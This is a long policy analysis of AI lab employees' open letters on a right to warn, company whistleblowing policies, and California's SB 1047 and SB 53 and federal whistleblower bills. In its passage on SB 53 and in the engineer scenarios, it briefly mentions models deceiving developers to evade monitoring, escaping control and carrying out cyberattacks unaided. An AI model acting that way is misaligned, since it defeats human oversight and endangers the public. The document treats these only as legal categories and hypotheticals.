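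This makes the letter poor evidence that AI companies were hiding a catastrophe in 2024, though its case for a right to warn doesn't depend on their having done so. Kokotajlo told The Markup that the people who worry would sometimes "turn out to be wrong", and that independent experts should check.

### Secret results and the timing claims

None of the three 2024 letters cites an unpublished result as evidence that danger was near. It is harder to establish whether the signers had such results in mind.

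Kokotajlo's forecast of an even chance of AGI by 2027 may have rested on internal information, because OpenAI had employed him to forecast AI progress. The Times reported only that he shortened his forecast after seeing how quickly AI was improving, which could refer to public releases, internal results, or both. His later forecasts suggest that internal information was not essential. In April 2025, a year after he lost access to OpenAI's unreleased models, he still expected highly capable AI agents by about mid-2028. If his forecast had depended heavily on OpenAI's secrets, it would probably have changed more after he lost access.

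The dispute over Aschenbrenner's document shows that timing a lab treats as confidential can be close to what it has already made public. Aschenbrenner told Patel that when he pressed OpenAI to say what confidential information he had leaked, it named a line about planning for AGI by 2027–2028. He replied that the Superalignment team had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon. Four years from that July 2023 announcement is July 2027, so anyone who read it could have worked out roughly the same date. The line also concerned planning, and a company can prepare for AGI by 2027 without thinking it likely by then. Still, an employee who had heard about this case might have hesitated to put any date in an open letter.

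The August letter's statement that "truly dangerous systems have not yet been built" was an inference from older models and public information, though it sounds like inside knowledge. Neither man could have known this about every lab. Both had left OpenAI before it announced, in late May, that it had begun training a new flagship model, according to the NZ Herald, so they couldn't have seen that model's test results as employees. The statement was probably right, given how modest the published risks of that year's models were.

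The September signers included current employees, some of whom may have seen unreleased models. Their phrase "may soon" was more urgent than the view of the experts in the Times story that July, who thought the dangers were years or even decades away. The difference could come from inside information, or from the fact that people who expect danger soon are more likely to sign a letter about it. Neither the statement nor the list of signers gives a reason for "soon".

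The 2026 statement is different because what companies believe about their own research is itself internal information. Some of the grounds for that belief were already public. Anthropic's endorsement, quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed to research on recursive self-improvement that the company had published the month before. Some signers also described from daily experience how much of their work Claude now did. Senior signers such as Pachocki and Kaplan had access to far more, including unreleased models and plans for the next ones. The statement doesn't reveal how much of their belief came from results that nobody outside the companies has seen.

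## How the AI companies responded

OpenAI responded to the Right to Warn letter the day it came out, mostly by pointing to steps it had already taken. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), a spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". The spokesperson also mentioned an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff and a Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. The hotline had been running since April, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI had announced the committee a week before the letter.

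OpenAI gave a longer reply to Android Authority, which published it in *AI insiders call for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024). The company said it had released all former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, but its message to them in May had left mutual agreements in force. OpenAI also warned that open discussion must not endanger the security of its technology, and that disclosures could help "bad actors" and weaken the US lead in AI. In effect, it politely refused the letter's fourth principle, which called for protecting staff who go public when everything else has failed. OpenAI did not explain what an employee should do if the hotline and the committee both ignored a serious danger.

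Google DeepMind did not immediately respond to Axios. Neither Axios nor Android Authority reported a reply from Anthropic or Meta, and none of the five current employees who signed worked at either company.

OpenAI gave the August letter even less of an answer. Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill* reported that the company objected to how the two men had described its position on SB 1047. OpenAI also pointed to Jason Kwon's letter about the bill, but Kwon wrote it a day before theirs, so it could not have been a reply to their charges.

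### The policies that companies published

In July 2024, Anthropic publicly renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That month, after whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's contracts, company spokesperson Hannah Wong said OpenAI had "made important changes" to its departure process (Whistleblower Network News, *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*).

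In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy, which was three pages long. No other company followed for more than a year. Anthropic published a policy in December 2025, but it covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous models. Anthropic has not released the internal policy that covers other misconduct. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its policy with a thirteen-page version.

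Google DeepMind and Meta had published no full policy by June 3, 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence. Transformer had asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, in December 2025 whether they would publish one, and neither answered. Meta told the institute that it has an internal policy and was writing a further procedure for reports about catastrophic AI risk. Those reports would all go to an internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, including any reports about the Chief AI Officer's own decisions.

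### Two independent assessments

Most of what outsiders know about these policies comes from the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, the whistleblower support group. Both are independent of the companies but not neutral. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and Stuart Russell, who endorsed the Right to Warn letter, sits on the panel that grades companies for the institute's index. AIWI campaigns for the companies to publish their policies.

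The Future of Life Institute rated 29 features of each company's whistleblowing system from 0 to 10, giving 0 where it found no information. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The order of the top three means very little. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, which lets investigators question a whistleblower without knowing their name, but its policy describes such a system, and AIWI had already listed this as a strength of the 2024 version. A score of 10 on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. Google's rating also depends heavily on its answers to a survey, because it has published so little.

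The ratings are more useful for seeing which of the letter's demands each company has met. The table gives the position in June 2026.

| Demand | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No non-disparagement agreements about risk | Dropped, except for mutual agreements | Renounced in severance agreements | Exception for safety reports, in unpublished rules | No exception found |
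| Anonymous channel | Yes, run by its Compliance team | Yes, for breaches of its safety policy | No anonymous two-way channel found | General integrity line; AI procedure still in development |
| Access to an outside body | Government authorities | Authorities and outside AI safety bodies | Authorities and outside AI safety bodies | Government authorities |
| Protection for public disclosure as a last resort | Only in the EU, in limited cases | None found | Yes, in unpublished rules | None found |

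Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement. An employee who leaves OpenAI today can normally call the company reckless without risking any equity. But OpenAI told the institute that it still has confidentiality clauses that "could impact some forms of public disclosure", with exceptions for internal reports and regulators. Most people leaving now can therefore criticise but not reveal the evidence, which is roughly the position Kokotajlo was in after he refused to sign.

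The companies have anonymous reporting channels but largely control them. Anthropic uses software from an outside firm, NAVEX, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Under the December policy, reports went to Jared Kaplan, who was the Responsible Scaling Officer at the time, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned Kaplan. The Right to Warn signers had wanted reports to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Anthropic has since added reporting channels and a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. The institute still gave it 0 for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives.

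### The engineer at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's longer policy is the easiest to test because it is public. Suppose the engineer from the earlier example works at OpenAI in San Francisco and still believes that managers have released a model with weak safeguards. OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate if she raises this in good faith, and the policy also covers contractors. She can report her concern anonymously through the Integrity Line. The company states that it cannot access the metadata that would identify her, but she cannot verify this.

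OpenAI's response depends on how it classifies her report. The policy separates misconduct, such as fraud or an intentional breach of safety rules, from "AI Safety Concerns", such as insufficient safeguards. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Her complaint is probably a safety concern, because nobody has clearly broken a rule. OpenAI sets no deadline for safety concerns and states that its review of them is not a formal investigation.

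The reviewers also address a narrower question than hers. They check whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and they can close the matter by finding that the company made it "with appropriate stakeholder involvement". If the managers had read her test results and released the model anyway, the process could end there, even if the model was dangerous. The reviewers may instead refer the matter to senior leadership or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but she has no right to require it.

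OpenAI can reasonably argue that people disagree honestly about AI risk, and that a company that formally investigated every disagreement would get little done. But the signers were worried about these very disagreements, where the company has accepted a risk that an employee thinks is too great for the public to bear.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version of the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier company and found that it significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI praised the new deadlines without mentioning that they appear only in the misconduct procedure. It also found no way to appeal, and noted that internal policies don't create legally enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so.

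The engineer's position has improved most if she wants to go to the government. OpenAI's policy lets her report to an outside authority without telling the company first, and it specifically mentions taking "potentially catastrophic safety issues" to California's attorney general. But the institute gave OpenAI 0 for protecting reports to outside AI safety bodies, while Anthropic and Google got 10. An organisation such as METR could probably judge her test results much faster than a state prosecutor could.

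OpenAI's policy still restricts what staff can tell the press. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it continues to distinguish between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which remains prohibited apart from legally protected disclosures. The policy's examples of misconduct include unauthorised disclosure of confidential information, "including media leaks". OpenAI's answer to a Future of Life Institute survey suggests broader protection. The survey asked whether companies protect staff who go to outsiders, including journalists, when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the most protective answer available, but added a note that mentioned only government agencies.

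OpenAI's staff in the European Union have more protection. According to an appendix, EU law may protect someone who goes to the media if the company or an authority fails to act in time, if the public faces imminent danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The engineer in San Francisco could be disciplined for calling a reporter, but a colleague in Dublin who had already reported a possible breach of EU law and heard nothing might be protected.

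Google got full marks for protecting disclosure to the media as a last resort. On paper, it is the only one of the four companies to accept something close to the letter's fourth principle. The institute's version is a little wider because it includes emergencies, which the signers had left out. But outsiders can't read Google's terms, and an employee would want to see the exact wording before relying on them.

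### What nobody outside can check

A good policy can still fail in practice. AIWI's *AI Companies*, its publication campaign page, found that none of the six companies it covered published how many reports they received or what happened to the people who made them. Publishing such information is not unusual, since slightly more than half of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases. Anthropic has promised to monitor its reporting system and have outsiders review it, and it once gave some informal figures on the system's use as part of a review with METR.

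Employees have some reason to hesitate before using these channels. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that about 75 percent of successful whistleblowers first reported internally, and that people who did so account for 95 percent of documented retaliation cases. If both figures described the same group, internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as people who went straight to the regulator (95/75 divided by 5/25). The groups differ somewhat, so the true ratio could be very different, but it makes sense that internal reporters would face more retaliation, since a company can't punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

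Some AI employees told AIWI in an anonymous survey that they didn't know their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". These few quotations come from people who chose to answer, so they can't show how common this fear is. OpenAI's policy at least addresses it by counting deliberate isolation as retaliation.

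### Disputes over retaliation

In January 2026, the same month it published its longer policy, OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. Sayidali and colleagues describe her as a senior safety executive and write that the company dismissed her within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, not because of those concerns. She denies discriminating against him.

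The timing is consistent with retaliation but is weak evidence of it. Safety staff object to products as part of their job, so a dismissal at almost any time might follow an objection. The complaint against her and OpenAI's investigation of it would be far better evidence, but neither is public. Sayidali and her co-authors argue that this uncertainty sends a message to everyone still at the company. They have a point, because a colleague who can't tell whether the dismissal was punishment for speaking may keep quiet either way.

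In a claim that a British employment tribunal can examine, an AI engineer of Palestinian heritage at Google DeepMind alleges that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his account and denies that it fired him for expressing opinions. His protest concerned who uses the technology rather than whether it is safe, but under Saunders's broad definition of a risk-related concern, the letter's principle of open criticism would arguably cover it.

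Meta's best-known dispute with a former employee has little to do with AI. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left and later published a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Transformer reports that when she appeared on stage in London in late 2025, she pointedly stayed silent whenever the conversation turned to Facebook. An AI researcher leaving Meta could reasonably take this as a warning. According to the summary of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), enforcing the agreement undermines Meta's otherwise reasonably good whistleblowing policy.

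Karl Koch of AIWI told Transformer that one AI company had sent his group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for better policies. He wouldn't name the company because he was still trying to work with it. In its late 2025 review, AIWI found no publicly reported case of retaliation at Anthropic.

### Which changes came from the letters

OpenAI set up its hotline, ended the exit terms and formed its safety committee before the Right to Warn letter was published, so the letter can't have caused these first concessions. Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had helped to expose the exit terms by refusing to sign them, so he did influence that change, but as an individual.

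Anthropic made its promise in July 2024, a month after the letter and two months after the scandal at OpenAI. Either could have prompted it, and because Anthropic competes with OpenAI for staff, it had an obvious reason to distance itself from OpenAI's contracts.

The letter more plausibly deserves some credit for OpenAI's decision to publish a policy in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2025 that OpenAI published it only after press reports about the company's non-disparagement clauses. Transformer points to headlines in July about contracts that seemed to require staff to get permission before speaking to regulators. Those headlines came from the SEC complaint, which LawAI attributes to people behind the letter. If LawAI is right, the signers helped bring about the policy through a legal complaint and the embarrassing coverage it drew, rather than through their request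 for voluntary commitments.

AIWI's campaign, which began in July 2025, is another indirect link. Its page quotes the Right to Warn letter at length, and its first signatories included former AI company employees. By November, Anthropic had told the Future of Life Institute that it planned to share more of its whistleblowing policy soon, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Anthropic published the policy a month later. OpenAI revised its own policy in January, after AIWI had sent it detailed criticism, but told the group that it had already been rewriting the document.

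New legislation probably influenced the contents of the policies more than the campaign did. AIWI said that Anthropic published its policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal, which is a little generous because Governor Newsom had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier. The law requires large developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks. It may not explain why Anthropic made its policy public, but it gave every large developer in California a reason to have one. OpenAI's policy names the law and links to the attorney general's reporting page. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

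The letter's fourth principle has had the least visible effect. OpenAI's only published protection for staff who go to the press is in its EU appendix, and it is based on a directive the EU adopted in 2019, five years before the letter.

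## How legislators and California's governor responded

The Right to Warn signers asked companies for voluntary promises. Two weeks later, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used their letter to argue for a law, SB 1047, which the committee heard on June 18, 2024. The staff opened their analysis with the letter and quoted the signers' complaint that companies had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risk. The staff wrote that SB 1047 "seeks to strengthen those obligations".

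### The Right to Warn letter in the Assembly

The staff mistakenly dated the Right to Warn letter June 2 instead of June 4 and credited it to OpenAI employees alone, although two signers came from Google DeepMind. Later in the analysis, they also quoted the 2023 pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction, but the Right to Warn letter was the most prominent of the three.

Most of SB 1047 was written before the letter. Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February, and by April the Senate Judiciary Committee was describing it as requiring safeguards against critical harms and setting up a state body to oversee them. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May.

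The employees seem to have influenced the bill's whistleblower section. On June 18, the section did not yet cover dangers that involved no rule violation, which were the signers' main concern. Wiener promised the committee he would work on broader protections, and the final bill covered such dangers.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because industry insiders had reported feeling muzzled by punitive nondisclosure agreements, and because she thought protection "should not be limited to the known risks of advanced AI". Her account is the best evidence that employees' warnings changed a bill, because she worked on the text. She didn't single out the letter, however, and may have been thinking as much of Vox's reports in May, which exposed OpenAI's exit contracts. Kokotajlo contributed to both the letter and the reports.

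The letters of August and September came too late to have a similar effect. The first arrived days before the Assembly's vote. The September statement was in effect addressed to Newsom alone. Both houses had already approved SB 1047, and he had until September 30 to sign or veto it, Axios reported.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the follow-up bill, reprints most of his reasons.

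Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The September signers, by contrast, had warned specifically about the most powerful models. Newsom had a point, because better training methods have since produced very capable models with less computing power than the bill's threshold. But that is an odd reason to leave the largest models unregulated as well. His objection also didn't apply to the whistleblower section, which covered reports about models of any size.

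Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model. It would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The employees worried about what a model can do, wherever a company deploys it. A chatbot that mostly writes shopping lists is still dangerous if it can also explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. The employees' approach makes more sense for the harms listed in SB 1047, while Newsom's suits harms such as biased hiring decisions, which the bill did not address.

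His third reason was a lack of evidence. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". More than 110 current and former employees had told him that severe risks might come soon, but they had offered no test results or dated forecasts. Some were probably not free to share such evidence. The bill's whistleblower section would have given the state a way to receive it from inside the companies, and Newsom gave that up when he rejected the bill.

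On one question, Newsom sided with the employees against OpenAI, which wanted to leave national security risks to the federal government. He wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Saunders and Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in August, but he did not indicate that he had drawn on it.

Newsom did not mention the employees, their letters or the whistleblower section, although he clearly knew that experts were worried. According to The Markup, he had said at an AI symposium in May that it was important to respond to inventors like Geoffrey Hinton who insist on regulation, but he also warned lawmakers not to "chase a shiny object". He never answered the claim that companies could feasibly test for these dangers and guard against them, which lab employees were best placed to make.

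The governor had to sign or reject the bill as a whole, so his veto blocked the whistleblower protections along with the audits and fines. AI lab employees still had only federal and state laws that the National Law Review called "piecemeal."

### The governor's working group

Newsom then asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so the bill's critics had little basis for claiming that Newsom had filled the group with people who supported it.

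The group published its final report in June 2025. Its position on whistleblowers was close to that of the Right to Warn signers. It noted that most existing whistleblower laws protect reports of legal violations, while a company that released a model in breach of its own safety policy might not be breaking any law. It suggested that legislators consider protecting a wider range of reports, perhaps following the example of "good faith" reporting in cybersecurity.

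They also compared AI companies with the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer. They wrote that frontier labs "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". The first premise of the Right to Warn letter is almost the same.

The group could have reached the same view without the letter's influence. Its passage on whistleblowers relies on a survey of existing laws, and anyone who read those laws with AI in mind would probably notice the same gap. The report still helped the signers' cause, because a governor who had ignored the employees would find it harder to ignore experts he had chosen himself.

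### How SB 53 changed before it passed

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started out largely as a whistleblower bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for an April 8 hearing, describes a version with only one other part, a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers. The bill's sponsors argued that AI researchers and engineers would probably be the first to know about a serious danger, and that company contracts might stop them from reporting it. The committee's staff added that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate AI models without help from insiders. The committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate later passed the bill by 37 votes to 0.

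After the working group reported, Wiener added transparency rules, which became the largest part of the bill. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a version whose whistleblower section also protected outside organisations hired to assess risk. On September 5, a week before the end of the session, amendments removed that protection and limited which employees could report a danger.

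| Feature | March 2025 | July 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could report a danger | All employees of a covered developer | All employees, and outside organisations that assess its risks | Employees responsible for the risk of "critical safety incidents" |
| Danger they could report | A "critical risk" | A "catastrophic risk" | A "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk |
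| Minimum harm | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| How the harm arises | No limit to one event | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Any that a model carries out or assists | Only those without meaningful human oversight |

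Nearly all these changes narrowed the protections, although the lower casualty threshold widened them slightly. The change to cyberattacks has received less attention than the loss of the outside assessors, but it may matter as much. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital is directing the model, so the final law may not cover even a very large attack of this kind.

The changes were big enough that the Assembly sent the bill back to Bauer-Kahan's committee. At the hearing on September 11, she allowed two witnesses on each side to speak for two minutes each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Senate accepted the final version two days later, 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

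SB 53, which Newsom signed, still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. His complaint that SB 1047 missed smaller models therefore also applies to SB 53. The business groups that had fought SB 1047 pointed this out and quoted his own working group's warning against thresholds based on a company's size. SB 53 does place a lighter burden on companies than SB 1047 would have. It has no mandatory audits, does not ban the release of dangerous models, and caps fines at $1 million per violation. This suggests that Newsom cared more about how much the rules burdened companies than about which models they covered.

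The evidence that the letters influenced SB 53 is weaker than for SB 1047. In *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, Booth (2025) reported for TIME that the protections respond to concerns raised by employees at companies like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But Wiener, the bill's author, credited the working group in the California Legislature's floor analysis, and did not say that the signers' letter was the reason for any of the bill's text. Kokotajlo, one of the signers, stayed involved in the debate. His AI Futures Project registered its support for SB 53, and the committee's staff cited *AI 2027* in a footnote about when AGI might arrive.

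### What SB 53 protects

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Employees of a frontier developer can also report dangers from its smaller general-purpose models.

**Who can report.** Only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. These are employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of a critical safety incident, which means one of the following:

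- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and the model kills or injures someone
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

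Other employees can still report violations of the law, including violations of SB 53 itself, under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code.

A covered employee can report a company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its work endangers public health or safety. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and stem from a catastrophic risk, which must be foreseeable and involve at least the minimum harm in the table above. The harm must come about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it escapes the control of its developer or user. Information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither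 does a fall in a company's share price.

A covered employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

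If a company fires a covered employee after she reports a danger and she sues, she must first show that her report probably contributed to the decision. The company then has to meet a demanding standard, proving by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether her treatment would discourage her colleagues from speaking up, and the company can't suspend the order by appealing. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

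Lawyers disagree about whether an employee who sues for retaliation could also recover damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the statute for not providing compensatory and punitive damages, and predicts further lawsuits over the omission. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the employee could claim damages. The institute is more worried about the state's own penalty for retaliation, which stays at $10,000 per violation, or about eleven minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

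### The dispute over the late amendments

Winshell (2025) made the harshest criticism in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, published in the San Francisco Public Press. He wrote that Wiener had made or accepted the narrower wording while bargaining with industry in the last weeks before passage. That wording excluded thousands of low- and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. He also reported that the working group had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

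Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that Wiener had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and that it no longer protected outside auditors and red-teamers, who look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it misbehave.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations would have preferred no special protection. They argued that SB 53 rewrote the state's "already robust" whistleblower law for a single industry. They wrote that existing laws already covered AI and gave the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as an example. They mistakenly described that act as protecting reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, a standard that comes from the law protecting federal employees.

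Their better argument was that researchers often disagree about what is dangerous, so two reasonable people could look at the same test and reach different conclusions about whether the danger is "specific and substantial". A rule that protects only reports of illegal conduct is easier to apply, but that is because it leaves out the cases that worried the Right to Warn signers.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the committee that the bill would provide "clear whistleblower protections". The protections are useful, but they are less clear than Anthropic suggested. The Institute for Law & AI finds that "covered employee" could mean a few people on a safety team or a large share of the company. Information security staff, for instance, arguably help manage the risk that someone will steal a model's weights. The institute thinks the term probably includes most employees whose work relates to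 AI safety in some way, but an employee deciding whether to report a danger would want more certainty.

A reasonable defence of limiting the rule to these employees is that they know most about the risks, so their reports are likely to be better informed than a salesperson's. But this doesn't justify excluding outside testers, who are often experts on these dangers. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argued that such outside organisations are best placed to oversee models because they don't have the same conflicts of interest as insiders.

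The Institute for Law & AI also criticised the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which it called unprecedented. Read literally, the law doesn't let a covered employee report a lawful activity that might kill 49 people. Few employees could confidently say whether a new model might kill 40 people or 60. The institute also noted that SB 53, unlike European Union law, doesn't protect a whistleblower's relatives from retaliation. This gap matters in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

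Even so, the institute concluded that SB 53 "greatly improves" AI safety law in California. Much of the improvement comes from the transparency rules, which legally require companies to follow their published safety plans and not to mislead people about catastrophic risks. Because breaking either rule is now a violation of law, section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports it, whatever her job.

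But the law may not cover every company whose staff signed the letters. In January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies the institute could identify from public information that had trained a model above the threshold. Anthropic may have crossed it since with its largest models. An employee there would need to know the training figures to be certain that SB 53 protected her.

### Congress

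Members of Congress began by writing to Sam Altman about OpenAI's contracts. Five senators sent a letter on July 22, 2024, and Senator Chuck Grassley sent another on August 1. Altman replied publicly on X at the start of August. He said that in May OpenAI had ended its non-disparagement terms and its power to cancel vested equity, and that it would give at least 20 percent of its computing power to safety work "across the entire company". In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth to the Superalignment team, so the new promise was easier to keep. The post did not include the figures Grassley wanted on how often staff had asked permission to speak to federal authorities. A week later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman further questions about whistleblowers and conflicts of interest.

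These letters responded to the leaked contracts and the SEC complaint. They came after the Right to Warn letter, but the timing alone doesn't show that it prompted them.

In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the first federal bill to create whistleblower protections specifically for AI employees. Sayidali and colleagues consider it the strongest proposal in Congress. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, without requiring that the danger threaten a minimum number of deaths. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger exists, and could report it inside or outside the company. Companies could not use contracts signed before a dispute to force it into private arbitration, where the public would not hear of it.

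The bill addresses almost exactly the signers' complaint about dangers that break no law. But its central phrase comes from much older protections for federal employees, under which courts have not required people to wait until a catastrophe is imminent. Grassley had also worked on whistleblower law long before the first open letter about AI. The letter probably helped make the case for the bill, and advocates still cite it, but its effect on Grassley is harder to establish than its effect on Bauer-Kahan's committee.

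In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence authorisation bill. Congress almost always passes that bill, so this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The amendment also covers contractors. The Great American AI Act, a broad bipartisan draft, also includes whistleblower protections. None of the three had become law when Sayidali and her co-authors wrote on August 20, 2026. Bills that haven't passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

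### One test result under four sets of rules

Suppose the engineer in San Francisco works for a company that has broken no law and has been honest about its model. Her tests show that a user can get the model to attack a regional power grid just by asking. She thinks the worst plausible attack would do $600 million in damage and kill nobody, and she reports this to the state attorney general.

Under the law in 2024, the company could have fired her for it, because section 1102.5 protected only reports of violations. SB 1047 would have protected her, because the damage is above its $500 million minimum and it covered attacks that people direct. SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, because the damage is below $1 billion and a person is directing the model. The federal bill would probably protect a similar report to a federal authority, because an attack on a power grid is a fairly specific danger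 to the public.

If the engineer reports that the model might attack the grid without being asked to and do $2 billion in damage, SB 53 protects her as long as testing for such risks is part of her job. The table also shows what would happen if two other people reported the same danger.

| Person and danger | Law of 2024 | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer; a user directs the attack; $600 million | No | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
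| Safety engineer; the model acts alone; $2 billion | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Product engineer; the model acts alone; $2 billion | No | Yes | Probably not | Probably |
| Outside tester on contract; the model acts alone; $2 billion | No | Yes | Probably not | Unclear, but covered by the 2026 amendment |

The answer under SB 53 can change if the company has published a strict safety plan. If the plan promises not to release a model with this ability until its safeguards pass a particular test, and managers release the model without the test, a company with more than $500 million in revenue has broken the law. Section 1102.5 then protects both engineers if they report the violation to any government agency, however small the likely damage. It still doesn't protect the outside tester, because it covers only employees. A company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less in its plan.

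Protection also depended on where a person worked. New York's general whistleblower law already covered substantial and specific dangers in 2024, including danger to a single person, and it extends to contractors. If all three people had worked in New York, they would have had a good claim to protection before any of the letters appeared.

California's rules don't protect an engineer who calls a reporter after the attorney general does nothing about her report. He could easily do nothing, since the Institute for Law & AI points out that he has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law. He can pass her report to the governor, the legislature or federal officials, but the public can't obtain it through a records request. Starting in January 2027, he must publish an anonymized yearly summary of the reports he has reviewed. Until the first summary appears, outsiders have no official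 count of how many lab employees have used the law.
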